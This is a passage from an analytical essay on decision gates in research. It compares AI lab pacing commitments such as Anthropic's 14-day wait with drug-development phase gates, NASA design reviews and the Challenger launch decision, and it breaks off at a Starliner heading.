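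Deadlines limit how long any one case can wait, but they do not give the reviewer more hours. In the queueing example, about 5% of cases would miss a three-day deadline at nine arrivals a day, and 22% would miss it at 9.5. Reviewers can also meet a deadline while applicants wait longer than it allows. Britain's 2004 clinical-trial regulations gave ethics committees 60 days to reach an opinion, but the clock stopped while a committee waited for an applicant to answer its questions, so an applicant who received questions could wait much longer than 60 days. Measuring from the end of one stage to the start of the next would show an organisation how much delay its gates cause.

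A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. US drug regulation has a default of go: a company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after the regulator receives its application, unless the regulator objects. Pi's rule for strangers is a default of stop. Neither is safe in general. Take the earlier example in which 30% of projects are bad, stopping a bad one saves $10,000 and losing a good one costs $15,000. If 22% of cases go unanswered, then out of every 100 projects

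- a default of go lets through about seven bad ones, at a cost of about $66,000;
- a default of stop ends about 15 good ones, at a cost of about $231,000.

Go is the better default here, but stop would be far better at an adoption gate where a bad result could cost $1 million. If the project's owner can resubmit, a default of stop works more like a hold and costs less.

Both defaults can weaken the gate over time. With a default of go, an overloaded reviewer approves work by doing nothing, and the record may look the same as if they had read the work. A default of stop lets a reviewer end a project without giving a reason. An organisation can reduce both problems by recording unanswered cases separately and treating a rise in them as a sign that it needs more reviewers or fewer submissions.

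### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Some gates are meant to cause delay. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls this wait an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits as one of five principles for AI legislation. The limits are intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

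The 14-day wait is a timed hold, in the terms used here. *When AI builds itself* argues that a credible pause in AI development has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The wait has a trigger, although the company itself judges whether a model advances the frontier. It ends after a fixed time, without a decision. As Häggström (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the commitment covers "the first 14 days after training" and does not mention a test the model must pass or a person who must approve its use. If testers found something worrying on day 13, somebody would have to step in to prevent the model's use on day 15, so the wait has a default of go. Anthropic may have other checks that would stop such a model, but the wait does not depend on them.

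A fixed waiting period has some advantages over a case-by-case decision. It guarantees testers a minimum amount of time, and nobody can cut it short by arguing that the model is obviously safe. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version for legislation. A company would file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. This is a form of provisional work, since the company can keep improving the model before it is allowed to use it.

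Other proposals make the end of a hold depend on evidence. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI developers, a company whose model fails a set of safety tests pauses some of its work and resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a newer idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Such a hold could last much longer than planned if the milestone proved difficult to reach, and a company under pressure would have a reason to declare it met.

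Anthropic's other recent delay falls between the two kinds. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. This delay is closer to a gate because someone has to decide in January whether to proceed, although Anthropic would be judging its own progress. The 14-day wait before a model's first use in capabilities research could become a gate in the same way if the company kept 14 days as the minimum but continued waiting by default until a named person had reviewed the test results.

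The 14-day wait slows research proportionally more when the rest of the work is faster. If a new generation of models takes 120 days to develop, the wait adds about 12%. If AI cut that to 12 days, the wait would more than double the total time. By Amdahl's reasoning, however fast the AI worked, the wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year in which each new model helped build the next. A 90-day wait would allow only four. Researchers can still use older models during the wait, so progress would not stop between rounds.

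Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait maintained throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a starting point for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

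Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if progress stopped completely during each wait, six generations of models would be delayed by only 84 days in total. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. The delay also gave Anthropic time to move staff to security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which an estimate of lost days does not count.

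## What do go/no-go decisions in drug development show?

Drug companies have put thousands of medicines through a similar series of gates, and in many cases they eventually learned whether the drug worked. Their record suggests that gates are most useful right after a cheap experiment that can show a project will fail. There is much less evidence that companies do better by making gates stricter or adding more of them.

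### From candidate to approval

A drug candidate is the one molecule a company picks to develop out of the many it has made or screened. After tests in animals, the candidate goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients, and it often enrolls a few hundred. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

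Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated how often programmes pass each gate from phase I onwards. The data cover 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug for one disease.

| Gate | Who decides | What the company must show | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | Company | The molecule acts on its target and looks safe and practical enough to develop | – |
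| First trial in people | Regulator and ethics board | Animal tests support a safe starting dose, and the plan protects the volunteers | – |
| End of phase I | Company | People tolerate the drug at a dose that might work | 47.3% |
| End of phase II | Company | The drug seems to help patients, and a large trial is worth its cost | 28.0% |
| End of phase III | Company | Large trials confirm the benefit well enough to support an application | 55.0% |
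| Approval | Regulator | The benefits outweigh the risks, and the company can make the drug reliably | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one programme in 15 that enters phase I ends in an approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has compulsory gates only before human trials begin and before a drug goes on sale. Once a company has permission to test a drug in people, it can move between phases without new approval, although it must submit each trial plan and the FDA can order a hold at any time. European Union rules are stricter and require authorisation for every trial. At the final gate, the FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, but IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Phases* (2025) lists a newer policy of approval based on one.

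A gate can have most of its effect before anyone reaches it. The regulator rejects few drugs, much as the software change boards approve over 90% of changes. But drug companies know the regulator's criteria years in advance and mostly apply with drugs that they expect to pass. If approval became automatic, they would have far less reason to pay for phase III, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that the gate is unnecessary.

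Companies also consider money at their own gates. Chancellor lists poor market prospects as a leading reason for ending projects, so some of the "failures" in the table are drugs that might have worked.

### Success rates over time

The 6.7% is the lowest figure in a series that began at 10.4% in 2014 and fell to 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The rate has probably stayed close to 6.7%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes that industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as in 2024. IQVIA sells data and consulting to drug companies.

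Other ways of counting give higher success rates. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, divided the number of new drugs approved by the number of active ingredients tested at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. The average was 14.3%, and individual companies ranged from about 8% to 23%. Much of the difference from 6.7% probably comes from what counts as a project. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, that is one success in four by Chancellor's method but one in one by Schuhmacher and colleagues' method. Their sample also leaves out small biotech companies, which may take bigger risks. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that industry-curated databases may be selective in what they include.

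The fall in the phase I pass rate is the most useful part of Chancellor's data for judging gates. More than 75% of programmes passed in 2006–2008, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–2023. Companies used to treat phase I mainly as a safety test. They now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, which lets them stop weak projects before the larger trials.

If the stricter gate had also been more accurate, the drugs that passed it should have done better in later phases. Suppose 20 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I work, and the gate passes 40 of the 100. If researchers choose the 40 at random, eight of them (20%) will work. If they have good evidence and choose 16 working drugs and 24 others, 40% will work. The gate is equally strict in both cases, and the difference in accuracy appears only in later phases.

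Success rates in phases II and III also fell. The stricter gate may still have been useful, because the drugs may have become harder to develop. Companies have already tackled many of the easier diseases, and a growing share of projects are for cancer, where only 4.7% of programmes that enter phase I lead to approval. Later gates may also have become stricter. But the industry's record contains no evidence that stopping more projects early was enough to raise the success rate of the rest.

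### Time between phases

Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Some of that is what the industry calls "white space", the time between the end of one trial and the start of the next. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these intervals grew by three months and that trials also took longer. Slides from ITIF (2024), a US think tank, put the time from the first patent filing or first human subject to launch at 11 to 16 years.

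Making the decision takes up only part of the white space. The company also has to analyse the data, design the next trial, make more of the drug and sign up hospitals, and a small company may have to raise money. Deciding a month sooner would save no time if manufacturing needed another six months.

### Quick win, fast fail

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly proposed a "quick win, fast fail" strategy. A company spends more on small, early experiments that settle whether a drug is likely to work, and accepts that more projects will end there. It then spends the savings on further candidates and on the few drugs that pass. The aim is for drugs to fail before phase III, where each failure costs the most.

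In the 2023 IQVIA paper *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, Roland, Fox and Baker show why it matters where in the pipeline drugs fail. They modelled a typical large company under three sets of pass rates. The table's figures for phase III programmes per success are calculated from those rates.

| Case | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Overall | Phase III programmes per success | Cost per approved drug |
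|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45% | 38% | 65% | 11% | 1.5 | $2.8 billion |
| Stricter phase I gate | 34% | 50% | 70% | 12% | 1.4 | $2.5 billion |
| More lenient gates in phases I and II | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% | 2.0 | $2.9 billion |

Both changes raise the overall success rate to 12%, but one cuts the cost per drug by $300 million and the other raises it by $100 million. With lenient early gates, the company has to run two phase III programmes for each one that succeeds. If an organisation rewards its early teams for the number of projects they pass on, its early figures could therefore improve for years before the failures appear in phase III.

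The calculation assumes that a stricter gate in phase I raises the later pass rates, but that did not happen across the industry. *Torching the Haystack* (2013), which also models the strategy, predicts that failing faster shortens the time to market and lowers costs. Such models explain why a good early test is valuable, but they can't show that companies have one.

Roland and colleagues quote Pfizer's chief scientist telling investors that the company's phase II success rate rose from 17% in 2017 to 53% in 2020. Success meant that a drug moved on to phase III, and Pfizer made that decision itself, so either better drugs or a more lenient gate could have raised the rate. Only the phase III results of the same drugs could distinguish these explanations.

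The same problem affects recent results for drugs developed with AI. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase I over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for other programmes at similar companies. In phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished phase III to compare. One likely reason, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, is that most AI-derived drugs act on well-understood biology, which makes unexpected safety problems less likely but doesn't make the drugs more effective.

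### AstraZeneca's five-part framework

AstraZeneca had a poor record in the 2000s. As BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) describes, the company brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, but they failed there at a higher rate. In 2011 it began to judge projects on five points:

- whether the drug acts on the right biological target for the disease;
- whether enough of it reaches the right tissue;
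- whether it is safe enough;
- whether the company has identified the patients most likely to benefit;
- whether it has commercial potential.

In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that the share of its candidates that successfully completed phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround* reports that the industry average fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, so AstraZeneca's improvement was not part of an industry-wide trend.

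The improvement is still hard to attribute to the gates. AstraZeneca also cut the number of projects sharply and improved the science behind its decisions, including how it tested targets and toxicity. It encouraged staff to look for the truth about a project instead of defending it. BioCentury objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a better test. A company that begins a reform after an unusually bad period can also expect some improvement by chance.

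A drug nominated in 2012 would rarely have finished phase III by 2016, so the 19% figure must combine the pass rates of different drugs at different phases. It also starts at candidate selection, so if a company rejects more molecules before that point, its success rate rises even if it produces no more drugs. Four successes take 100 candidates at a 4% success rate but only about 21 at 19%. Needing fewer candidates would save a lot of money, but it would not give patients more medicines.

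The independent figures are less striking. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted 17 approvals from the 129 ingredients that AstraZeneca tested between 2006 and 2022, or 13.2%, slightly below the average for the 18 companies. That period includes the bad years and ends before many of the newer drugs could have reached the market, so the figure does not refute the improvement. Chancellor, however, writes that AstraZeneca's run of approvals is no coincidence. On this evidence, the framework as a whole probably helped, but nobody has measured how much of the gain came from the decisions rather than from better experiments.

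### Lilly's Chorus unit

Eli Lilly tried something closer to a test of the decision itself in 2001, when it set up Chorus, a small separate unit to take drugs from candidate selection to proof of concept, the point at which small trials show that a drug is likely to work without obvious serious side effects. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes a staff of 24 who planned the experiments and hired outside firms to carry out most of them. They valued an experiment by how much it changed the estimated chance of launch, whether up or down. Nobody at Chorus followed a drug into later development, so a go decision didn't give them a new project to run.

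One drug in the article, given the name X32, was a possible treatment for psychosis. Three years into development, brain scans showed that little of it reached the central nervous system. The team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on for two more years. X32 was close to becoming a very expensive false go when Lilly gave it to Chorus, which needed seven months of small trials to show that it did nothing for patients.

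Another drug, 4AB, was a false stop. Lilly had dropped it before any trials in people because similar molecules affected patients' vision. Chorus found a way to measure whether the drug was working, ran several small trials and saw no vision problems. By 2008 the drug was in late phase II, and early data suggested it was safe and effective.

Chorus received a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development but supplied a considerably larger share of the drugs due to enter late phase II trials. It worked almost twice as fast as the standard process at less than a third of the cost. But by the end of 2007, the unit had finished work on only seven drugs and recommended four, too few to tell whether its choices did better in phase III. Lilly may also have given it drugs that suited short trials. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus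 as still running more than ten years after it began.

In both examples, Chorus changed the evidence as well as who made the decision. A stricter committee with only the brain scans might have stopped X32 two years earlier, but no committee could have rescued 4AB without a new experiment.

The article also describes a chemicals company that at first changed only its gates. It introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines, but project champions always found the numbers they needed to pass, and the failure rate stayed the same. Productivity improved after the company began to recruit people with a truth-seeking temperament for the early stage. This is one of the few cases in which a company added only gates, though it is a single unnamed company and other things may have changed as well.

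A drawback of Chorus's approach is that work such as improving the manufacturing process waits until the drug has passed. The article suggests separating the two stages if 20–40% of projects reach the late stage, 70–90% of those succeed, and the late stage costs between five and 50 times as much per project. Phase III falls short of the 70–90% success range at today's rates, since a drug that enters it has only about a 50% chance of approval (55.0% × 91.8%).

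### Why failing projects continue

X32 continued for years after the warning signs appeared, and drug researchers consider this common. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, argue that the main obstacles are people's behaviour and company culture rather than a lack of good tests. Scientists are optimistic about their own projects and reluctant to abandon one that has already cost a lot. Companies make this worse by setting targets for the number of projects that advance. A team can meet such a target by moving a drug that will fail into phase II, but gets no credit towards it for proving that the drug doesn't work.

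Their remedies include rewarding good decisions whatever the outcome, dropping progress targets that have no quality standard, and telling staff how their early decisions turned out. Without this feedback, the people who approved a drug may never learn that they were wrong if phase III takes place eight years later in another department.

In *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) expect small start-ups to be less ruthless about stopping drug projects, although many companies hoped for the opposite. A start-up with one drug has nothing else to work on if it stops developing that drug, and its investors often plan to sell the start-up to a larger company, so they have a reason to play down the risks.

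McMeekin and colleagues also describe a paradox in which speeding up the successful drugs can delay the first approval. In an invented example, a company tests one drug at a time and one in ten works, so it can expect nine failures before its first success. If a success takes ten years and each failure takes four, the average wait is 10 + (9 × 4) = 46 years. Suppose the company shortens a success to eight years by skipping the early experiments that expose bad drugs, so each failure now takes five. The average wait rises to 53 years. If it instead keeps successes at ten years and cuts each failure to three, the average wait falls to 37. Real companies test many drugs at once, which shortens these times, but a failing project still uses staff and money that could go to another project.

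*终止新药研发项目为何如此困难? (ipsvirus, 2015)*, a post on a Chinese virology forum about the article by Peck and colleagues, includes a commentary arguing that their plan to end projects quickly would have stopped some of the most successful drugs in history. The first animal test of a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, showed no effect. The antidepressant Prozac failed its first phase II trial. In one class of drugs that reduce stomach acid, the first to enter trials was too toxic. The commentary compares choosing between projects to predicting an Olympic champion from a school sports day, where the hopeless runners are obvious but it is hard to choose between the best.

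These examples show that false stops can be enormously expensive, but they are famous because the drugs succeeded. Thousands of other drugs failed an early test, would have failed again, and were forgotten. The examples are a better reason to avoid relying on one poor result than to avoid stopping early. Redoing the test with a better experiment, as with 4AB, can protect a promising drug without giving every project unlimited chances.

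### Seamless and adaptive trials

Some companies now combine two phases in a seamless trial. For example, it might test three doses, drop the two that work less well and continue with the best one as a phase III trial. An adaptive trial is any trial in which researchers use early results to change how the rest runs, for instance by adding patients or ending a treatment group. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that seamless trials, and programmes that skip a phase, became more popular over the past decade, and that success rates calculated phase by phase fail to capture such trials.

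The cancer drug pembrolizumab is a well-known example. Its first trial in people started as a small safety study and grew to more than 1,000 participants as researchers added groups of patients. The FDA first approved the drug in 2014, based on results from that trial.

A seamless trial removes the white space between phases II and III, but the company has to prepare for phase III before it knows whether the drug has passed phase II. At current rates, 72 of every 100 drugs would fail phase II and the preparation for them would be wasted. Starting early is worthwhile only if the time saved on each success is worth more than about 2.6 times the cost of preparing for one drug (72 divided by 28). This approach is the opposite of Chorus's policy of waiting, and it makes most sense when the early evidence is unusually strong or patients have no other treatment.

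Regulators allow this flexibility if the company accepts limits elsewhere. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the FDA asks companies to write down in advance what may change and under which rule, and to show that the design controls the risk of a false positive, which rises with repeated looks at the data and with picking the best dose. It also asks them to limit who sees the early results. Usually an independent committee reviews the data and applies the rule, while the company's own team does not see them. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation* describes how FDA staff analysed companies' proposals for adaptive trials from 2008 to 2013 and published advice on writing them.

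These trials still have a gate, but the company does most of the judging when it writes the rule. PACE-SIMS works in much the same way. A researcher approves the plan, and the agent then applies it to each measurement.

### How far the comparison holds for AI research

Drug trials cost far more than most AI experiments. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $670.8 million and 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer trials, including the cost of failures. A run of CodeScientist costs about $4, so the experiment is itself the cheap early test. Drug development is a much closer comparison when a result moves from a small trial to a full-size training run, because the cost rises by far more than the factor of five to 50 that Harvard Business Review suggests for separating the stages.

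The value of a gate before an expensive step depends on how well the early test predicts that step's result. Many drugs that work in mice fail in people, much as Anthropic's weak-to-strong method produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

Moderately improving a poor early test can help as much as generating ten times as many ideas, although AI makes the latter tempting. Suppose that ideas' early scores and true values both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The top scorer out of 100 ideas will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than average, and the top scorer out of 1,000 about 1.62. If the correlation rises to 0.65, 100 ideas are enough to reach about 1.62. This fits AstraZeneca's decision to pursue fewer projects and study each one more carefully.

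Drug gates also exist to protect people. Nobody can undo a dose that has injured a volunteer, so a gate before the first human trial would be justified even if it lost money. Most AI experiments put nobody at risk, and a bad one wastes computing time. The safety argument for gates still applies to experiments that are dangerous in themselves and to adoption, when a model may reach millions of people who, unlike trial volunteers, never agreed to be tested on.

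An AI company usually has no outside regulator at the end of its pipeline. It writes the criteria for adoption, judges its own results and can lower the standard if a competitor is ahead. Drug companies can fool themselves at every internal gate, as Lilly did with X32, but they eventually have to convince a regulator with no stake in the project. Without that outside check, stricter internal gates may only lead teams to prepare better arguments, as happened at the chemicals company.

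AI research has a large advantage over drug development because researchers can often find out sooner whether a decision was right. A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether a go decision was right, and checking whether it was wrong to stop a drug would take another set of trials. Running 20 rejected CodeScientist ideas five times each would cost about $420, and within days it could give whoever rejected them the feedback that Peck and colleagues want for drug researchers. This works only for questions that a quick experiment can answer. If a new data filter makes a model slightly worse at conversation, the company may not find out until people have used the model for months.

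## What do engineering design reviews show?

Engineers use more detailed gates than drug companies do, with written criteria for each review and rules about who may judge the work. Their record suggests that the criteria help when someone enforces them, but large projects often go ahead without meeting them. In one case, NASA's reviewers repeatedly accepted a fault they had known about for years, and it eventually killed seven people.

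### NASA's sequence of reviews

NASA divides a space project into phases, from the first concept to disposal, and holds technical reviews throughout. NASA (2023) describes these reviews in NPR 7123.1D, its systems engineering rules. A companion document, NPR 7120.5F, covers management decisions. NASA listed that version as valid until August 2026, so some details may have changed since.

Suppose a team is building a space telescope. It has to get through four main reviews before launch.

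| Review | What the team hands over | What it has to show | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements | A list of what the telescope must do | The requirements serve the mission, are achievable, and have a preliminary method for checking them | Defining the system, then a preliminary design |
| Preliminary design | A first design, with plans for assembly and testing | The design should meet the requirements at acceptable risk, and any new technology is ready or has a backup | Detailed design |
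| Critical design | The full design, in enough detail to build from | The design meets the requirements with room to spare, and the parts will fit together | Building and testing |
| Flight readiness | Test results and the final certificate for flight | The telescope and its rocket are acceptably safe, and someone has examined every open problem | Launch |

Each review has entrance criteria and success criteria. NASA's software handbook defines entrance criteria as the activities and products a team must complete before the review can begin. For the preliminary design review, the team must have resolved problems from earlier reviews, or have a plan to do so soon, and must have agreed the success criteria with the review's chair. One to three months before the review, the project manager, the chair of the review board and the head of the NASA centre jointly judge whether the project will be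 ready. This keeps reviewers from spending days on an unfinished design.

Reviewers then judge whether the project meets the success criteria. NASA recommends 21 criteria for the preliminary design review, covering cost, safety, spare weight, whether a factory could make the parts, and other matters. It expects each project to adapt the list or justify leaving it unchanged.

The criteria become stricter as mistakes become harder to undo. A team may leave some items "to be determined" at the requirements and design reviews if it has a plan and a date for settling each one, but it must have settled them all by the flight readiness review.

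### Who reviews and who decides

NASA separates the people who assess a project from the official who decides whether it continues. Under its management rules (NASA, 2024), an independent Standing Review Board takes part in most reviews, subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The board's chair and the project manager then brief a management council. One named official, the Decision Authority, makes the decision at what NASA calls a key decision point. For a project that costs over $2 billion or carries people, the Decision Authority is NASA's Associate Administrator, who may delegate the role.

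The separation makes sense because a telescope can be technically sound and still not be worth its price. A board that doesn't decide whether to fund or cancel a project also has less reason to soften its findings.

The Decision Authority signs a memorandum that records the decision, the budget, the schedule and any conditions. Chapter 3 of an older NASA handbook describes a conditional go, in which the project continues but must fix certain problems by an agreed date. A project that fails may get the chance to redo its work.

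A decision point can follow one review or more than one. The preliminary design review leads straight to a decision point, while the critical design review and a later review of assembly plans both feed into the next decision point. Engineers can therefore examine the design more often than senior managers have to rule on it.

One of the criteria is the chance that a project will finish within both its budget and its schedule. Managers estimate this before a project worth more than $250 million enters detailed design. NASA normally plans for a 70% chance, and the Decision Authority must justify in writing any decision to accept less. If the estimates are accurate, about three in ten projects planned at that level will still overrun. The estimates can therefore be checked later against the share of projects that overrun, which is much harder to do with a criterion such as "the cost is credible".

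NASA also appoints "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health. The project doesn't fund them, and their own organisation signs their performance appraisals, so a project manager has less power to punish them for reporting bad news. They must formally agree before a project accepts a remaining safety risk, and the people who would be exposed to the risk must consent too.

Anyone on a team who disagrees with a decision can raise a formal dissent with managers at least two levels above the original decision, and can take it as far as the head of NASA. In the meantime, the project manager may continue "at risk" after telling the next level of management. As with other provisional work, the step may be irreversible by the time anyone rules on the dissent.

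NASA (2013) traces the technical authorities and the protection of dissent to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Hold points and witness points

Builders use smaller gates inside each stage. A contractor and client usually agree on an inspection plan that marks some steps as hold points and others as witness points.

At a hold point, work stops until a named inspector agrees that it can continue. US nuclear safety rules require builders to mark these points in the project's documents and bar people from inspecting their own work. A typical hold point comes just before workers pour concrete over steel reinforcement, because nobody can check the steel afterwards.

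At a witness point, the contractor tells the inspector when the step will take place. The inspector may attend, but work goes ahead by default if nobody comes, so a witness point causes much less delay than a hold point.

Witness points catch repeated mistakes much more reliably than single ones. If an inspector attends one in five at random and recognises every fault, the inspector has a 20% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the contractor makes the same mistake at ten witness points, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 89%. The same arrangement would suit a batch of similar AI experiments, with hold points only for the few that use up something irreplaceable.

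### Weapons programmes that pass without the required knowledge

A review with excellent criteria can still let through work that doesn't meet them. The best-documented examples come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

In 2005 GAO found that weapons programmes that began development with mature technology exceeded their first full estimate of development cost by an average of 9%, compared with 41% for programmes that began without it.

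This supports checking the technology first, but it doesn't prove that waiting would have saved all of the difference. A programme that starts with unproven technology is often more ambitious, so it might have cost more than expected anyway. The comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting, such as using an old aircraft for another five years.

HSToday reports that major programmes were still proceeding with limited knowledge in a GAO review of data from 2018 and 2019. In July 2026, GAO published an assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, on which the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. MeriTalk reports that many of them still rely on immature technologies. According to Inkstick, the average time to deliver a new capability has risen to over 12 years, and several programmes postponed their intermediate milestones without setting a new delivery date.

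The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft that flies from carriers, is one of the late programmes. Army Times reports that it will be ready for first use two and a half years later than planned, and that testing could lead to design changes that delay it further. A design review is supposed to identify such changes before the aircraft is built, although some faults appear only in flight.

These figures are poor evidence that gates themselves fail, because they describe how programmes perform under gates that managers often don't enforce. A manager who stops a programme at a review may lose its funding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has to secure long-term money before it knows what the military needs, so the commitment already exists by the time of the review.

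GAO has also changed its criteria for good development. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, a set of slides on GAO's work, describes a move from criteria based on linear development to ones based on repeated cycles of design and testing. GAO says that leading companies let their cost and schedule goals change with customers' needs and still finish quickly. It chose those companies because they were successful, so others may have worked the same way and failed. Still, the change is a reason to be wary of copying the older, linear sequence into AI research, where an experiment can take hours.

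### Do late fixes cost more?

The usual argument for early reviews is that errors cost far more to fix later. In software, people associate this argument with the engineer Barry Boehm. His *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on data from several large projects in which fixing a faulty requirement after delivery could cost 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. For small projects, he put the ratio closer to four or five.

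In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested whether software faults take more work to fix in later project phases. Across 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, late fixes did not take consistently or substantially more work than fixes made soon after the fault arose. The researchers suggest that the extra work may have been a product of older methods, or may occur only in certain kinds of projects.

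Both findings could be right. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers review designs and code early and record their time. Those reviews may have removed the faults that would have taken the most work to fix later. The study also measured the work of fixing a fault but not the harm it does to users. In 1981, programmers had slower computers and fewer automated tests, and shipping a correction could mean sending out tapes.

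There is no need for a general multiplier in an AI pipeline, because the cost of repeating a stage is usually on the bill. With the costs from the earlier filter example, a bad plan wastes more the later someone notices it:

| When someone notices the bad plan | Work wasted |
|---|---|
| Before coding | $0 |
| Before training | $20 |
| After training | $1,020 |
| After the report | $1,070 |
| After adoption | $6,070 |

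Fixing a mistake takes far more resources once a project reaches training or adoption, but the other steps add little. In a project that consists only of quick coding, a late fix might take few more resources than an early one, as Menzies and colleagues found.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to seal each joint, but cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, and the morning was unusually cold.

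NASA had known about the fault since 1981, when engineers found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight. Damage recurred on later flights. In July 1985 the managers in charge of the boosters placed a formal constraint on launches because of it, but they waived the constraint for every later flight through Challenger's last.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that these managers followed the review procedure and weren't knowingly breaking the rules to save time. After each case of damage, engineers ran tests and calculations, concluded that the risk was acceptable and reported this at the next readiness review. Each safe flight then became evidence for accepting the damage again, and somewhat worse damage after that. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of departures from the design the normalization of deviance.

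Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, argued that the rings were not designed to burn at all, so the damage was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint. Some at NASA had claimed that the rings had a safety factor of three, because the gas had burned only a third of the way through them.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

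The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe. At a readiness review, the people who want to launch should have to prove it is safe. Reversing the burden of proof changed the default from stopping the launch to allowing it.

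The evidence was stronger than it looked that night, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Those had taken place in both warm and cold weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The link to temperature is clearer when the flights without damage are included. Engineers had examined the boosters from 23 flights and found ring damage on seven. Rings were damaged on all four flights with a joint temperature below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones would be only 0.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the case, since the 65°F line was chosen after looking at the data, but it would have been a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

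A reviewer who sees only the damaged flights needs the missing results to interpret the ones shown, as does a reviewer who sees only the best of 20 data filters.

### Starliner

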